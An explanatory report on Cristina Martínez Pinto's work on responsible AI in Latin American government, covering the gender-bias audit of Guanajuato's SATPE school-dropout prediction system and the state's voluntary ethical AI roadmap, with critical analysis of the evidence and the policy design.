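# Cristina Martínez Pinto on responsible AI adoption by Latin American governments

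## Who is Cristina Martínez Pinto, and what does she mean by responsible AI in government?

Cristina Martínez Pinto is a Mexican technology-policy specialist who founded and runs PIT Policy Lab, an organisation that advises governments and international bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). PIT stands for public interest technology, the practice of designing and using technology for the common good. Her best-documented government projects are both in the Mexican state of Guanajuato. In one, her team looked for gender bias in a system that predicts which pupils may leave school. In the other, PIT Policy Lab worked with the state's innovation institute and UNESCO's Mexican office to write a plan for ethical AI. The OECD (2026) includes the plan in its catalogue of national and local AI policies.

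### Career

Martínez Pinto studied international relations at the Tecnológico de Monterrey and earned a master's degree in public policy at Georgetown University. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, she previously worked as a digital development consultant at the World Bank, led the AI for Good Lab at C Minds, and co-founded IA2030Mx, Mexico's national AI coalition. C Minds designs policies and pilot projects for new technologies in emerging countries.

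Her work at the lab already involved government. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Benefit Everyone in Latin America*, an undated Opinno article from when she directed the lab, describes her work on federal and local policy in Mexico. This was part of a wider effort that included the Inter-American Development Bank, universities and non-profit groups, and that addressed school dropout among other problems.

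PIT Policy Lab began during the pandemic as C Minds' first spin-out, according to *Cristina Martínez Pinto*, a short biography from the Beeck Center, a research centre at Georgetown. The World Economic Forum's *PIT Policy Lab* page lists the lab's activities as research, policy advice, pilot programmes and technology product development. Martínez Pinto is now also a nonresident scholar at Rice University's Baker Institute, whose *Cristina Martínez Pinto* page lists her as a member of two UNESCO networks. She is neither a regulator nor a builder of AI models, but her organisation runs many of the projects she writes about, which matters when reading her accounts of them.

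### Public interest technology

Martínez Pinto's fullest statement of her position as sole author is *Diversidad, equidad e inclusión en la práctica*, an article in the Social Innovations Journal. She presents public interest technology as an opportunity for people with different kinds of training, technical or not, to use digital tools for the common good. She calls it an emerging field, more common in the United States than elsewhere, with newer initiatives in countries such as Spain, Brazil and Mexico. In her view, human rights should guide how people design, develop and deploy technology, and responsible use should rest on diversity, equity and inclusion.

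The article gives little of the reasoning for starting there. Martínez Pinto makes a longer argument in *Inteligencia Artificial centrada en los Pueblos Indígenas*, a UNESCO report she wrote with Luz Elena González Zepeda (González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto, 2023). The report begins with who builds AI, citing an estimate that in 2019 it was developed by about 10,000 people in seven countries. A small group with similar backgrounds chooses the data and decides what information counts, so the products fit other populations badly. Bias can come from training data that do not represent the people under study, or from errors of method, such as mistaking correlation for causation or applying a result from one setting to another.

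On this account, exclusion also reinforces itself. Poverty and badly executed policy keep communities offline, so people there do not gain digital skills. Without those skills they do not enter the technology industry, and its products do not reflect what they know. The report cites skills figures from the UN's economic commission for the region, in which only 7 per cent of people said they had ever written a computer program.

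The argument is weak where it infers a model's errors from the make-up of the team that built it. González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto have no figures on developers in Latin America, so they use surveys from the United States and Canada, which put the Indigenous share of technology workers at 3 to 4 per cent. Those surveys measure representation and don't test how any particular system performs. Checking a model's errors directly gives better evidence, and Martínez Pinto's Guanajuato team did this for the dropout system.

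Martínez Pinto's idea of inclusion also covers the people whose labour goes into AI, including crowd workers who transcribe audio, label images and moderate content through online platforms. PIT Policy Lab and three partners interviewed more than 60 women in Latin America who do this work. Three quarters said they did it on top of caring for their families, and over half had to negotiate their family duties before they could do it. The team built a platform to connect workers and recommended pay audits, open pay rates and effective complaint channels. Martínez Pinto reports no figures on whether the project's tools raised anyone's income.

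### Tools that fit local conditions

Part of her case for local tools is technical. The 2023 report describes how two researchers at Mexico's national university tried to build machine translation between Spanish and five Indigenous languages with 985 training phrases. An older statistical method worked better than neural networks, which need more data. Results were worse for Wixarika, which packs more units of meaning into each word, than for Nahuatl. The researchers judged the results too weak for a stand-alone product. Their figures date from 2018 and don't show how well current systems perform, but developers still have little training data for languages with few written translations.

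Governments and international bodies can run projects *for* Indigenous peoples without their active participation, run projects *with* them, or support projects *of* Indigenous peoples, who lead the work themselves. González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto, who borrow this distinction from Roberto Múkaro Borrero of the Taíno people of Puerto Rico, prefer the third approach. They also argue for Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of a people to own, control, access and possess data that come from them or concern their members, knowledge and territory. Their example of a violation is Whisper, a speech-recognition system that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. They say OpenAI used Indigenous peoples' speech without attribution or consent.

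Local control can also mean that nobody builds the tool. Researchers working with partners in Oaxaca planned a chatbot for interpreters of Indigenous languages and held three workshops with the interpreters. The plan assumed that an organised community would take the lead, but none existed. The team concluded that the chatbot was not viable. González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto present this as a useful result and praise the team's research protocol, although elsewhere in the same report they urge governments to promote AI for preserving languages.

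### What she asks of governments

Her projects with governments are based on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The recommendation is not binding. Under it, states should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system and make sure the benefits reach groups such as women, people with disabilities and Indigenous peoples. The provisions on data are the most concrete for a public agency. Whoever handles personal data should have a legitimate aim and a valid legal basis, and states should keep checking the quality of the data used to train AI systems. The recommendation also encourages states to use AI to preserve endangered languages and to examine how translation software and voice assistants affect those languages.

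González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto call these aims "responsible use of technology", a phrase they take from a World Economic Forum working group. An organisation that uses technology responsibly in this sense analyses risks thoroughly, tries to reduce the harm it finds, includes a variety of people in its decisions and builds trust among its staff and the public. Martínez Pinto had already used the phrase in *Uso Responsable de Tecnología en América Latina y el Caribe*, a 2021 guide she wrote with Elina Castillo Jiménez and lists among the references to her article. The Forum's version is aimed largely at technology companies. A ministry is in a different position because the pupils whose school records it holds cannot move them to a competitor.

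The article fits a ministry's needs more closely because its advice grew out of the dropout project. Martínez Pinto wants officials to consider what could go wrong while they are still designing a system, and to consult the people with a stake in it. They should also set criteria for data and AI decisions that are consistent with ethics and human rights, and give affected groups a way to express their views. Where a government already has policies on AI and personal data, she would add an ethical perspective to those before creating new instruments. She also asks agencies to measure results, address bias in their data and keep human supervision over decisions that rely on AI.

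Most of this is work an agency does on itself. It helps a ministry that wants to find its own mistakes, but it does not give a parent the right to an explanation or anyone outside the ministry the power to stop a bad system.

### From inclusion to jobs and trade

Her principles have changed little since her years at C Minds, though she now covers a wider range of subjects. As director of the AI for Good Lab, she was already working for responsible and inclusive AI, and she wanted more women in technical posts and in leadership. Her tone then was hopeful. She told Opinno that C Minds helped businesses, governments and individuals to "reap the benefits of the digital economy". The 2023 report is harsher. In it, she and her co-author argue that AI systems reproduce colonial ways of knowing and need decolonising. The harsher tone may come partly from the subject or from her co-author, so it is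 weak evidence that she changed her mind.

In 2025 and 2026 she co-wrote two texts on work and trade. According to Rice University's *Baker Institute symposium explores AI and future of work*, she helped lead a Baker Institute initiative on AI and US-Mexico relations. A report from the initiative appeared in May 2025. Ferreira, one of its four authors, writes in *New report on AI and The Future(s) of Work* that it covers regional cooperation, shifts in US regulation and the effects of generative AI on Latin American workers.

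The second text is a working paper of July 2026, with Martínez Pinto as the third of four authors. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of North American Manufacturing*, Sánchez García, Aparicio González and colleagues (2026) examine how AI and robots will affect Mexico's export industry. They describe three possible futures and rate the worst as the most likely, with modern export plants pulling ahead while small firms and many workers cannot adapt. They report that among Mexican companies that use some digital technology, only 2.1 per cent use AI, compared with 18.7 per cent of large enterprises. About 65 per cent of the country's employment is at high risk of automation. They base their ratings on a matrix of their own judgements about how strongly four factors affect one another, so "high likelihood" is an expert opinion without a numerical probability. They recommend large-scale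 retraining, support for small suppliers and regular public reporting on jobs and automation.

Exclusion is still the concern, but it now covers two problems. The 2023 report describes communities harmed by AI that outsiders built, sometimes with the communities' own data, while the 2026 paper describes small firms that suffer because AI never reaches them. A government could take both problems seriously, though the first is a reason for restraint and the second for faster adoption.

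She writes repeatedly about the risks of bias, exclusion, misuse of data and weak institutions. The 2023 report's discussion of generative AI covers stereotypes in text and images and the use of people's data without consent. Neither her article nor the 2026 paper discusses dangers from much more capable systems, such as a loss of human control, so neither is a basis for attributing a view on them to her.

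### Federal rules in Mexico

At least one Mexican legislator has raised that danger. On 11 February 2026, Karina Ruiz (2026), a senator from the governing party, Morena, presented a bill for a national AI law. The bill's preamble lists algorithmic bias, failures of responsibility and transparency in public bodies, and loss of control as AI moves from human management to technological independence.

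Her bill was one of many. In April 2025 the lower house's gazette, the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), published a proposal from Gabriela Georgina Jiménez Godoy and other Morena deputies for a federal law on the ethical, sovereign and inclusive development of AI. That December Guerra (2025), a Green Party senator, wrote in another bill that Mexico had been using AI for six years without regulating it. In February 2026 Ricardo Monreal, who leads Morena's deputies, said in an AI-generated video that it was time to legislate (Cámara de Diputados, 2026). A month later President Claudia Sheinbaum proposed an electoral reform that would have required labels on AI-altered election content. *Reformar para dominar*, a critical commentary on that reform, places it among dozens of AI bills before Congress and questions whether a labeling rule belongs in the constitution. These records end in the spring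 of 2026, so they do not show whether Congress passed a general AI law later that year.

Mexico also has nonbinding guidance on AI. UNESCO's 2024 assessment of Mexico, which another team wrote, advised the country to map its AI sector, create a legal framework, design governance bodies and issue a national strategy. The federal science ministry, Secihti, and the government's digital agency, ATDT, have issued a declaration of ethical principles for AI.

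Some agencies already have legal authority to use AI. R3D, a Mexican digital-rights group, points to Article 32 of the country's intelligence law, which lets authorities produce intelligence by applying AI tools to information from a central platform. The platform connects public and private databases, and the law set its launch for early April 2026. R3D objects to concentrating so much personal data in one place, given the powers the law gives security authorities. Martínez Pinto's recommended approach is hard to apply here. An education ministry can invite parents and teachers to discuss a dropout model, but an intelligence service has little reason to consult the people whose data it analyses, and a voluntary checklist would not require it to.

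## What did her team change in Guanajuato's school-dropout system, and did it help?

The Early Action System for School Permanence (SATPE, its Spanish acronym) predicts which pupils in Guanajuato's public lower secondary schools are likely to drop out. Most of them are 12 to 14 years old. According to the *Política Integral de Permanencia y Recuperación* of the Secretaría de Educación de Guanajuato, the state education ministry, more than 15,000 pupils drop out at this level each year, a rate close to 4 per cent. The problem is worst among boys, low achievers and the most marginalised pupils.

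Martínez Pinto's team examined an early version of the model and found that it failed to identify some at-risk girls. The team says it corrected this, but published accounts do not show whether the correction reached the version that schools later used. There is no good evidence that SATPE as a whole reduced dropout.

### From school records to a coloured list

The ministry has tracked pupils from preschool onwards in its records since 2008. SATPE combines these records with the state's catalogue of schools, information about teachers, and results from RIMA, a survey that measures what pupils have learned. In *SATPE*, a study for the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, Ricaurte and Nájera (2024) describe how the system turns this information into a prediction.

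The system uses XGBoost, a free and widely used machine-learning method built on decision trees. A decision tree sorts pupils with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pupil has failed a subject or missed more than a certain number of days. One small tree predicts badly, so XGBoost builds many in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. It learns from the ministry's past records, which show which pupils eventually left.

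SATPE weighs 16 variables to give each pupil a percentage risk of dropping out. It then converts the percentage into red for the highest risk, yellow for some risk or green for none. Schools receive the list with an action framework that suggests steps for head teachers, teachers and families. Any benefit to pupils depends on what adults do after reading the list.

The first version ran in the 2022–2023 school year in 671 schools, about half of the state's public lower secondary schools, with a control group and an intervention group. Schools received their first lists of at-risk pupils in early 2023. The following year the ministry extended the system to all 1,342 schools, added data and adjusted the model.

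Antenalabs, a private technology company, developed the model for the first phase. It had also helped the ministry standardise the databases that feed the model, according to the OECD's *Educational Trajectories*, a 2022 case description. The World Bank gave technical help with building and evaluating the model. The ministry writes that the bank also financed the project from the start, but the state government told Ricaurte and Nájera that the bank gave only technical assistance and that the state and the bank had signed no legal agreement.

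### The search for gender bias

In early 2022 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) opened the Equitable AI Challenge, a competition for ways to find and reduce gender bias in AI. USAID chose 28 semi-finalists and brought them together to form partnerships. PIT Policy Lab partnered with Itad and Athena Infonomics, two international development consultancies, and a group called Women in Digital Transformation. Martínez Pinto writes that their proposal was one of five to win a grant.

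The project ran from September 2022 to April 2023, according to Itad's *USAID's Equitable AI Challenge* (2022). The ministry had only begun training its model in the second half of 2022, so the team worked with early results. This was a good time to look for errors, since few schools depended on the list yet. The findings describe an early version of the model, which the ministry has since changed.

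The team used AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM that contains measures of bias and methods for reducing it. For a dropout model, the most useful measures compare errors between groups. An analyst takes all the girls in the data who later left school and counts how many the model had rated green. That share is the miss rate for girls:

*miss rate for girls = girls who left but were rated green ÷ all girls who left*

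The analyst does the same for boys. If the rate for girls is higher, the model misses girls more often. The toolkit can also compare false alarms, meaning pupils the model rated at risk who stayed in school.

A simpler measure compares the share of girls the model rates at risk with the share of boys, without checking who actually dropped out. That could mislead in Guanajuato, where more boys than girls drop out. An accurate model would rate more boys at risk, and forcing the two shares to match could introduce new errors.

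AI Fairness 360 offers corrections at three stages. Before training, an analyst can give more weight to certain records, such as those of girls who dropped out. During training, the analyst can add a penalty for unequal results. After training, the analyst can change the ratings themselves, for instance by putting a girl on the list at a lower predicted risk than a boy would need. Deleting gender from the data may not work, because other variables can carry much of the same information.

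A lower cut-off for girls finds more of those who would drop out, but it also flags more who would have stayed. Teachers then spend time on pupils who did not need help, and some pupils are wrongly labelled as at risk. A ministry may reasonably accept this, but it should know how many pupils are affected.

Martínez Pinto, Itad, Athena Infonomics and USAID all name the toolkit in their accounts of the project, but none of them says which measure or correction the team chose. The consortium also produced a separate document on gender bias in early-warning systems, *Prevenir y Mitigar el Sesgo de Género* (2023), which Ricaurte and Nájera describe as a set of policy recommendations.

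### What the 4 per cent means

Martínez Pinto writes that the team identified and mitigated a gender bias of 4 per cent, which wrongly classed girls as "sin riesgo", or not at risk. Her partners describe the figure as a share of at-risk girls. According to Athena Infonomics' *Equitable AI in Education*, the bias could have led the system to misidentify up to 4 per cent of them. USAID also gives "up to" 4 per cent in an online account of its AI projects. Itad's *Promoting more equitable and ethical AI use* (2024) omits "up to" and gives the number as four in every 100.

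These may be different quantities. Suppose 1,000 girls are going to leave school. If the model misses 4 per cent of them, it rates 40 girls green. That alone does not establish a gender bias, because the model might also miss 4 per cent of the boys. If it instead misses 24 per cent of the girls and 20 per cent of the boys, the gap is 4 percentage points. The model then misses 240 girls, but only 40 of those misses come from the difference between girls and boys.

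The 4 per cent figure is probably the difference between the model's miss rates for girls and boys. If the model had missed only 4 per cent of at-risk girls in total, it would be unusually accurate for a forecast of who will leave school. More likely, it was already missing a larger number of girls, and the bias added about four more per 100. But none of the four accounts gives the miss rate for boys, so this is a guess.

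The accounts also omit the number of pupils in the test. If it covered 200 girls and 200 boys who had left school, with miss rates around 20 per cent, a 4-point gap between them could easily be due to chance, but that would be unlikely with several thousand of each. The ministry has enough records for a test of that larger size, though the team may have used a smaller sample.

Itad goes further and writes that the work is helping to ensure that 4 per cent more girls get the support they need to finish school. This does not follow from the finding. In the example above, the model already found 760 of the 1,000 girls, so finding another 40 would be an increase of about 5 per cent. More importantly, those 40 girls would have been added to a list, and whether they got support would depend on their schools.

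No account gives a figure for the bias after the correction, so it is also unclear how much of it was removed. USAID mentions "technical adjustments to the AI system". The ministry writes that it updated and improved the model for 2024, as version 0.2, but does not mention gender. New data can bring an old bias back, so someone would have needed to repeat the test. The ministry's technical staff could have done it, because Martínez Pinto's team had trained them to use the toolkit on other models. Neither she nor the ministry reports testing version 0.2.

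### The guide, the checklist and the recommendations

The consortium also gave the ministry written advice in USAID's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Guide* (2023), an introduction for local policymakers that uses education as its main example. It covers five principles: transparency, avoiding harm, fairness, clear responsibility, and decisions that a person can understand. Its seven suggestions range from public discussion to legal standards and rules for particular sectors.

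The guide's cases are its most useful material. One is a British algorithm from 2020 that favoured pupils from private schools and well-off areas over high achievers in state schools. The lesson for officials is to look for risks before using a system, which demands more of them than most of the guide's general principles do. Other passages leave questions open, such as who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake, and an agency that wants to run a dropout model has to answer that one itself.

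USAID's *Checklist for AI Deployment* (2023) is more practical. A team with different kinds of expertise answers 30 questions in about 15 minutes, scoring one point for each yes. The questions fall into six groups of five:

- laws and policies
- how the institution makes decisions
- risk
- consultation
- procurement
- what happens when the system reaches the end of its life

A score below five in any group means officials should reconsider the design or whether the project is feasible. They should first answer the questions at the start of the design phase and return to them later.

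Several questions in the consortium's checklist would have been useful for SATPE. Officials have to state whether they regularly analyse the data for gender differences and publish information about that analysis, whether they keep a record of changes to the model, and whether the people affected can get a clear description of how it works. But the consortium published the checklist in July 2023, after SATPE's first lists had gone to schools.

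The scoring also has a weakness, since answering yes to half the parts of a multi-part question earns the full point. An agency can get the point for data quality by assigning responsibility for the system and publishing its datasets, without testing them for bias. It can get the point for fairness by having an audit system and an approval process, without using a fairness tool. For transparency and accountability, it only needs to describe the method publicly, even if families have no way to complain. A government could therefore score 30 out of 30 without doing the kind of test that found the problem in SATPE. The checklist is useful for prompting discussion, but a full score is poor evidence that a system is fair.

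Martínez Pinto also draws five policy recommendations from the project, and her advice to governments on consultation, ethical criteria and human supervision comes from them. She writes that ministry officials are using the guide and checklist across their projects and plan to train teachers in AI ethics, though this is her own account of her organisation's work. Ricaurte and Nájera, who studied the system independently, mention the recommendations but do not examine whether the ministry followed them.

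### Pupils' rights over their data

Ricaurte and Nájera reviewed public documents, filed transparency requests and interviewed three people from the public and private sectors who had worked on SATPE. The transparency requests are the strongest part of the study because they produced official answers missing from the project's promotional accounts.

Parents had given their children's data to the ministry for school administration, under a general privacy notice. When the ministry began using the same data to predict dropout, it decided it did not need a new notice because the old one already covered the use of data to "integrate or modify databases" and for operational and statistical purposes. Some parents had given express consent, while for others the ministry relied on tacit consent.

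Ricaurte and Nájera accept that this wording covers the ministry's collection and processing of the data. But Mexican law also gives people the right to see their personal data, correct it, have it deleted and object to its use, and they argue that for SATPE these rights "remain an afterthought", with no specific provision. A parent who reads the general notice would not learn that a model rates their child's risk of leaving school, so the parent is unlikely to ask for the rating or challenge a wrong attendance record behind it.

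In Itad's *Mitigating AI gender bias in an international development context* (2023), the consortium partners describe urging the ministry to go well beyond its initial focus on privacy and data protection. They were right that privacy rules alone would not reveal a gender bias, but a year later the ministry still had basic work to do on privacy. The recommendation to involve affected people would have helped with privacy if the ministry had applied it to parents.

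### Did fewer pupils leave?

Ricaurte and Nájera write that SATPE "has not contributed to reducing school dropout". The officials they interviewed still found it useful, because it made school managers more aware of the problem. The conclusion deserves some weight because the researchers were independent and had access to people inside the project, but they did not measure the system's effect. They did not compare pupils in schools that used the list with similar pupils in schools that did not, and they published in October 2024, soon after the first year of statewide use.

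The state's overall dropout rate also cannot show whether SATPE helped, because schools were recovering from the pandemic and the ministry was running other programmes at the same time. In October 2023, for example, staff and volunteers visited about 16,000 young people who had left school, and 3,300 of them returned. Visits like these could lower the rate even if SATPE had no effect. The economy or local violence could also push more pupils out and hide a benefit from SATPE.

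The first year of SATPE had a comparison group, which a causal evaluation needs. Once all 1,342 schools had the system, the state had no public lower secondary schools without it to use for comparison. The ministry lists "results of the World Bank evaluation" among its milestones for 2023 but does not give them. Ricaurte and Nájera also mention a World Bank report on how the system was developed and introduced, and a state government report on its implementation, but they cite no estimate of the effect on dropout from either.

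*Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, by Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, reports on a randomised trial covering 4,000 schools in Guatemala. The programme cut dropout between primary and lower secondary school by 4 per cent, or 1.3 percentage points, mostly with resources the government already had. Early warning can therefore work in a country with limited money when schools also act on the warnings, though the effect in Guatemala was modest. The same proportional fall in Guanajuato would keep about 600 of the 15,000 pupils in school each year. That would be worthwhile, but hard to detect in statewide figures without a comparison group.

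Correcting the gender bias could do much less than that. Suppose 6,000 of the 15,000 pupils who leave are girls, and the correction finds another 4 per cent of them, or 240 girls. Even if they all stayed, the dropout rate among the state's roughly 340,000 lower secondary pupils would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. A better measure of the correction is whether girls at risk are now as likely to be noticed as boys at risk. They may be, but the published figures are too limited to confirm it.

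A more accurate warning helps a pupil only if the school can offer something that addresses the reason for leaving. The ministry names money problems and lack of interest as the main reasons pupils leave. Some girls leave because of pregnancy, early marriage or unpaid care work, and boys more often leave to earn money. A teacher with an accurate list can call a family or arrange extra lessons, but cannot replace a teenager's wages.

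It is unclear whether schools still use SATPE. Ricaurte and Nájera described it as operating in all public lower secondary schools in 2024. A new state government took office that year, and keeping pupils in school is one of five priorities in the Secretaría de Educación de Guanajuato's *Programa Sectorial de Educación 2025-2030* (2025). Its list of acronyms includes RIMA, the survey that supplies data to the model, but not SATPE. This is weak evidence that schools have stopped using SATPE, since the ministry could have renamed the system or placed it under another programme.

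## What does the Guanajuato roadmap ask a state government to do?

The Guanajuato roadmap is a 2024 plan for the ethical development and use of AI in the state. It asks the government to train officials, run AI pilot projects, set rules for data, study the effects of AI systems and create ethics committees. All of this is voluntary. By late 2026 the state had reported a great deal of training, but there was little public evidence of the rules or the committees.

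*Hoja de ruta hacia el desarrollo e implementación ética* (Tróchez Ardila, Aparicio González et al., 2024) sets out the plan's measures and explains how they were arrived at. Lucía Tróchez Ardila and Edgar Aparicio González, senior consultants at PIT Policy Lab, coordinated the work. Martínez Pinto helped draft it, as did Juan Antonio Reus Montaño, director of the state's innovation institute, and two of his staff. UNESCO's office in Mexico gave technical guidance and published the result, with a notice that the views are the authors' own. The institute would have to carry out the plan it helped write, and many of the figures on progress since then come from its director.

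Martínez Pinto also signed one of the prefaces. In it she hopes the plan will inspire other states and regions to write their own frameworks for governing AI, and to put people's well-being and human rights first. She also wants them to copy the method, which she calls co-creation.

### Who was in the room

The team first mapped the organisations that influence AI in Guanajuato or are affected by it. It then held four in-person workshops in July and August 2024 for government, universities, businesses and entrepreneurs' groups, and an online workshop on the UNESCO Recommendation. At each in-person workshop, participants heard a talk about ethical AI in their sector and then listed the problems and opportunities they saw. More than 60 people took part in all. According to the annexes, 60 people attended the in-person workshops, with 19 from universities and research centres and 17 from government,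 which leaves 24 from business and entrepreneurs' groups.

The government participants came from the ministries of education, health, finance, security and human rights, among others. León was the only one of the state's 46 municipalities to send anyone. The annex lists no parents' association, patients' group, trade union, digital-rights organisation or data-protection authority. The state government writes in its preface that civil society organisations took part, and a few entries in the annex, such as a technology programme for girls, might qualify. But no participant clearly represented the people whose records a public agency would feed into a model.

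Men outnumbered women by 39 to 21. One annex describes this as a gender balance but lists gender balance as a difficulty a page later. Tróchez Ardila and colleagues also say they had little time and had difficulty mapping the important organisations and choosing representative participants. They recommend more participation by civil society when the state writes a full AI strategy. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Roadmap Toward the Development and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Guanajuato* (2026), attributes the limited engagement to the tight timetable.

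This falls short of Martínez Pinto's own advice to consult the people with a stake in a system, although a general document does less immediate harm than a model that rates individual pupils. Agencies could still consult people about each system later, but none of the measures for government requires them to. The main text opens the proposed forums to all government agencies, while a summary table in the annex adds citizens. The measures also don't include a way to complain about a decision made with AI, which people who had lost a benefit or a school place might have asked for if consulted.

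### Three phases

The plan has five lines of action: skills for AI, digital literacy and lifelong learning, laws and rules, collaboration between sectors, and public awareness. It divides the measures for each sector into three phases. Those for government are:

| Phase | Measures for government |
|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge and activation | Hold forums where agencies share experience; run and evaluate joint pilot projects; train officials in the uses and risks of AI |
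| 2. Deployment of intelligent solutions | Diagnose the needs of agencies and citizens; write frameworks for data use and analyse the impact of AI; set up ethics committees |
| 3. Leadership in ethical innovation | Create policies that other regions can copy; set up an observatory to study AI in the public sector; keep training officials and the public |

Putting training first makes sense, since officials who have never used AI will struggle to write rules for it. But agencies would also start pilots in the first phase, before the second phase brings data rules, impact analysis and ethics committees. That makes less sense, because a pilot, like the first version of SATPE, can already use real people's records and affect how officials treat them.

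Elsewhere in the document, Tróchez Ardila and colleagues do warn of "discrimination by design" when nobody assesses the risks from the beginning, and they quote a workshop participant who complained that people often act only after something has gone wrong. Moving impact analysis and some basic data rules into the first phase would fix most of the problem.

### What officials said they lacked

The most ambitious request from the government workshop was for a data policy common to all state agencies. One participant said agencies kept information in silos. A common policy would set out which agency may share a record, for what purpose, how accurate the record has to be and who is responsible for a leak. The education ministry could build SATPE largely from records it already held. A project that also needed health or welfare records would have to settle those questions first.

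Silos can protect people, though. If a record of a clinic visit stays with the health ministry, it cannot affect how a school or the police treat the patient. A good common policy would therefore limit sharing as well as permit it. The plan's second phase calls for "frameworks" for data use but does not commit the state to the single policy that officials wanted.

Officials also had no rules for buying AI ethically. Such rules matter because governments often depend on outside suppliers, as the ministry did for the first SATPE model. An agency has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract, when it can still insist on seeing test results and error rates. Most existing ethics policies did not mention AI. Health researchers, for example, had procedures for ethics and risk but no rules on using AI. The main legal protection officials cited was the law on personal data held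 by public bodies.

Breaches of personal data were among the risks officials mentioned most. They also worried that agencies could not explain their current pilots well enough to withstand public scrutiny. One pointed out that a bad forecast costs public money and, in a disaster, causes deaths. Their concerns about generative AI were false news and copyright.

Some agencies said they followed outside ethical guides. The document's footnote for this cites USAID's guide, which PIT Policy Lab helped produce during the dropout project. So the guide may have reached officials beyond the education ministry, though PIT Policy Lab also led the writing of the document.

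### Diagnosing the need first

The plan's most practical rule is that an organisation should diagnose its needs before adopting any AI tool, so that it does not buy one just because AI is fashionable. It should only then choose between an existing product and a new model, and decide whether to work alone or with a partner.

Officials named chatbots for public enquiries as one use of AI. An agency might want one because many people start a permit application and never finish it. Before buying anything, it could ask 200 of those people why they stopped. Suppose 120 lacked a document that another state agency already holds, 50 did not understand the form and 30 could not get to the office during opening hours. A chatbot could explain the form to the 50, and it might help some of the 30 if it could also accept applications. It could explain the document requirement to the other 120, but they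 would still need the two agencies to share a record or the first agency to stop asking for the document.

In that case the agency should fix the paperwork and then check how many people still give up. If a clearer form solves the rest of the problem, the agency does not need AI. The survey would cost little compared with a software contract, and it would give the agency a baseline for judging the chatbot if it bought one.

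The rule's weakness is that the agency checks its own reasoning. A director who has already promised a chatbot can write a diagnosis that recommends one. Publishing the diagnosis before the purchase would make that harder, but the plan does not require it.

### Guidance without duties

None of the measures creates a legal duty. Most address the government as a whole and do not name the agency that should act. The measures have no budgets, although academics at the workshops had warned that funding might not continue. The phases have no dates, even though one annex describes the result as a framework with objectives, actions and time limits.

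The safeguards are similarly loose. Agencies should analyse the impact of AI, but the plan does not specify which systems this covers or whether the results become public. UNESCO's method for ethical impact assessment and the checklist from the dropout project are listed as further resources. The ethics committees would sit inside the government and supervise and evaluate its use of AI, with no stated power to stop a system.

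Tróchez Ardila and colleagues present their roadmap as a basis for a state AI strategy, not as law, and want the next administration to write its measures into the official government programme. It is fair to judge the plan as a first step, but a lot then depends on whether the state follows up.

The Guanajuato roadmap cites two foreign models with features that it lacks or that have not lasted. In 2020 Helsinki launched an AI register, a public list where residents can look up the AI systems their government uses and what each one does. The roadmap includes no such register. Its observatory would study examples of AI in the public sector and publish lessons from them, but only in the last phase, and a collection of examples can leave out systems an agency would rather not discuss.

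The New York example was already out of date. Tróchez Ardila and colleagues describe the city's Automated Decision Systems Task Force as a group that reviews and regulates the systems its agencies use. But the city created it in 2018 to make recommendations, and its work ended with a report in November 2019, so it is a poor model for permanent supervision.

There is still a good case for voluntary guidance that agencies can follow in stages. Guanajuato's officials lacked both rules and shared data, and the state's municipalities differ widely in how far they have adopted digital services. If a law required a full bias audit from an office where nobody could perform one, the office would probably hire a consultant to produce the paperwork. Staged advice is also common in the region. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Modelo de referencia para politicas de IA en el sector publico* gives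 officials a step-by-step guide to what they can do now.

The argument against voluntary guidance is that it works best on agencies that already want to be careful. The security ministry sent someone to the government workshop, but the plan wouldn't stop it from buying a surveillance system without an impact analysis.

Jalisco, a neighbouring state, chose a firmer approach in 2024. *Políticas y disposiciones generales en materia de IA y gobernanza de datos* (Moya Sánchez, 2025) presents a 12-article policy for the whole state administration. The policy prohibits AI that promotes discrimination, as well as invasive surveillance without consent or legal justification. Agencies must ensure that humans supervise decisions and must follow risk criteria from named offices. The first stage of any project includes an ethical review, before anyone collects data. The policy also covers data governance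 across the administration, which Guanajuato's officials said they were missing. Moya Sánchez, the state's director of AI, mentions no penalties and gives no evidence that agencies comply, so Jalisco's policy may not be stricter in practice.

A lack of capacity is a good reason to delay difficult tests, such as comparing a model's errors for girls and boys, but a much weaker reason to delay simple duties. An agency can publish each system's name, purpose and responsible official without a data scientist. Guanajuato could have made publishing these details compulsory from the start and left the rest as guidance.

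### What the state has done since

Most of the reported follow-up is training. In August 2026, Reus Montaño said that more than 11,000 public servants in Guanajuato had learned to use digital tools (Martínez Padrón, 2026, *Muestran en CercanIA Fest de Irapuato cómo aprovechar la IA*). The OECD entry, which relies on the state's figures, lists 8,236 public servants trained in AI. The state has also written a digital agenda for 2030.

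Technology companies pay for much of this. *Gigantes tecnológicos ofrecen casi 127 mil apoyos en Guanajuato para capacitarse* (Jiménez Mayagoitia, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Canva, Meta and Mastercard offered 200,000 free training places in 2026, and that people had used 73,098 of them by mid-September. Microsoft provided about 71,000 of those, including almost 11,000 for state and municipal employees. The totals for public servants probably overlap, so adding them could count some people twice.

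The figures show that the state can reach many people, but they do not measure what anyone learned, and many of the places were for introductory courses. Under the plan, officials were to learn about the risks of AI and how to reduce them. Some of the new courses have different aims. Meta's programme for 30,000 women, for instance, will teach them to promote their products on WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, all of which Meta owns. That may help a small business, but it does not prepare an official to question a supplier. Quadratín Bajío's *Impulsan capacitación en inteligencia artificial para mujeres de Guanajuato* (2026) reports that the state was still adding courses in November 2026, with workshops for women in several municipalities.

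The government has also launched Esperanza, an AI assistant meant to make official paperwork easier and improve communication with residents, according to Noticias NPI's undated article *Guanajuato da un salto hacia el futuro con el programa Guanajuato Inteligente*. The government said that more than 26,000 people had helped shape the wider programme. That is far more people than were consulted on the roadmap, but it is unclear from that figure whether they were asked if they needed an AI assistant.

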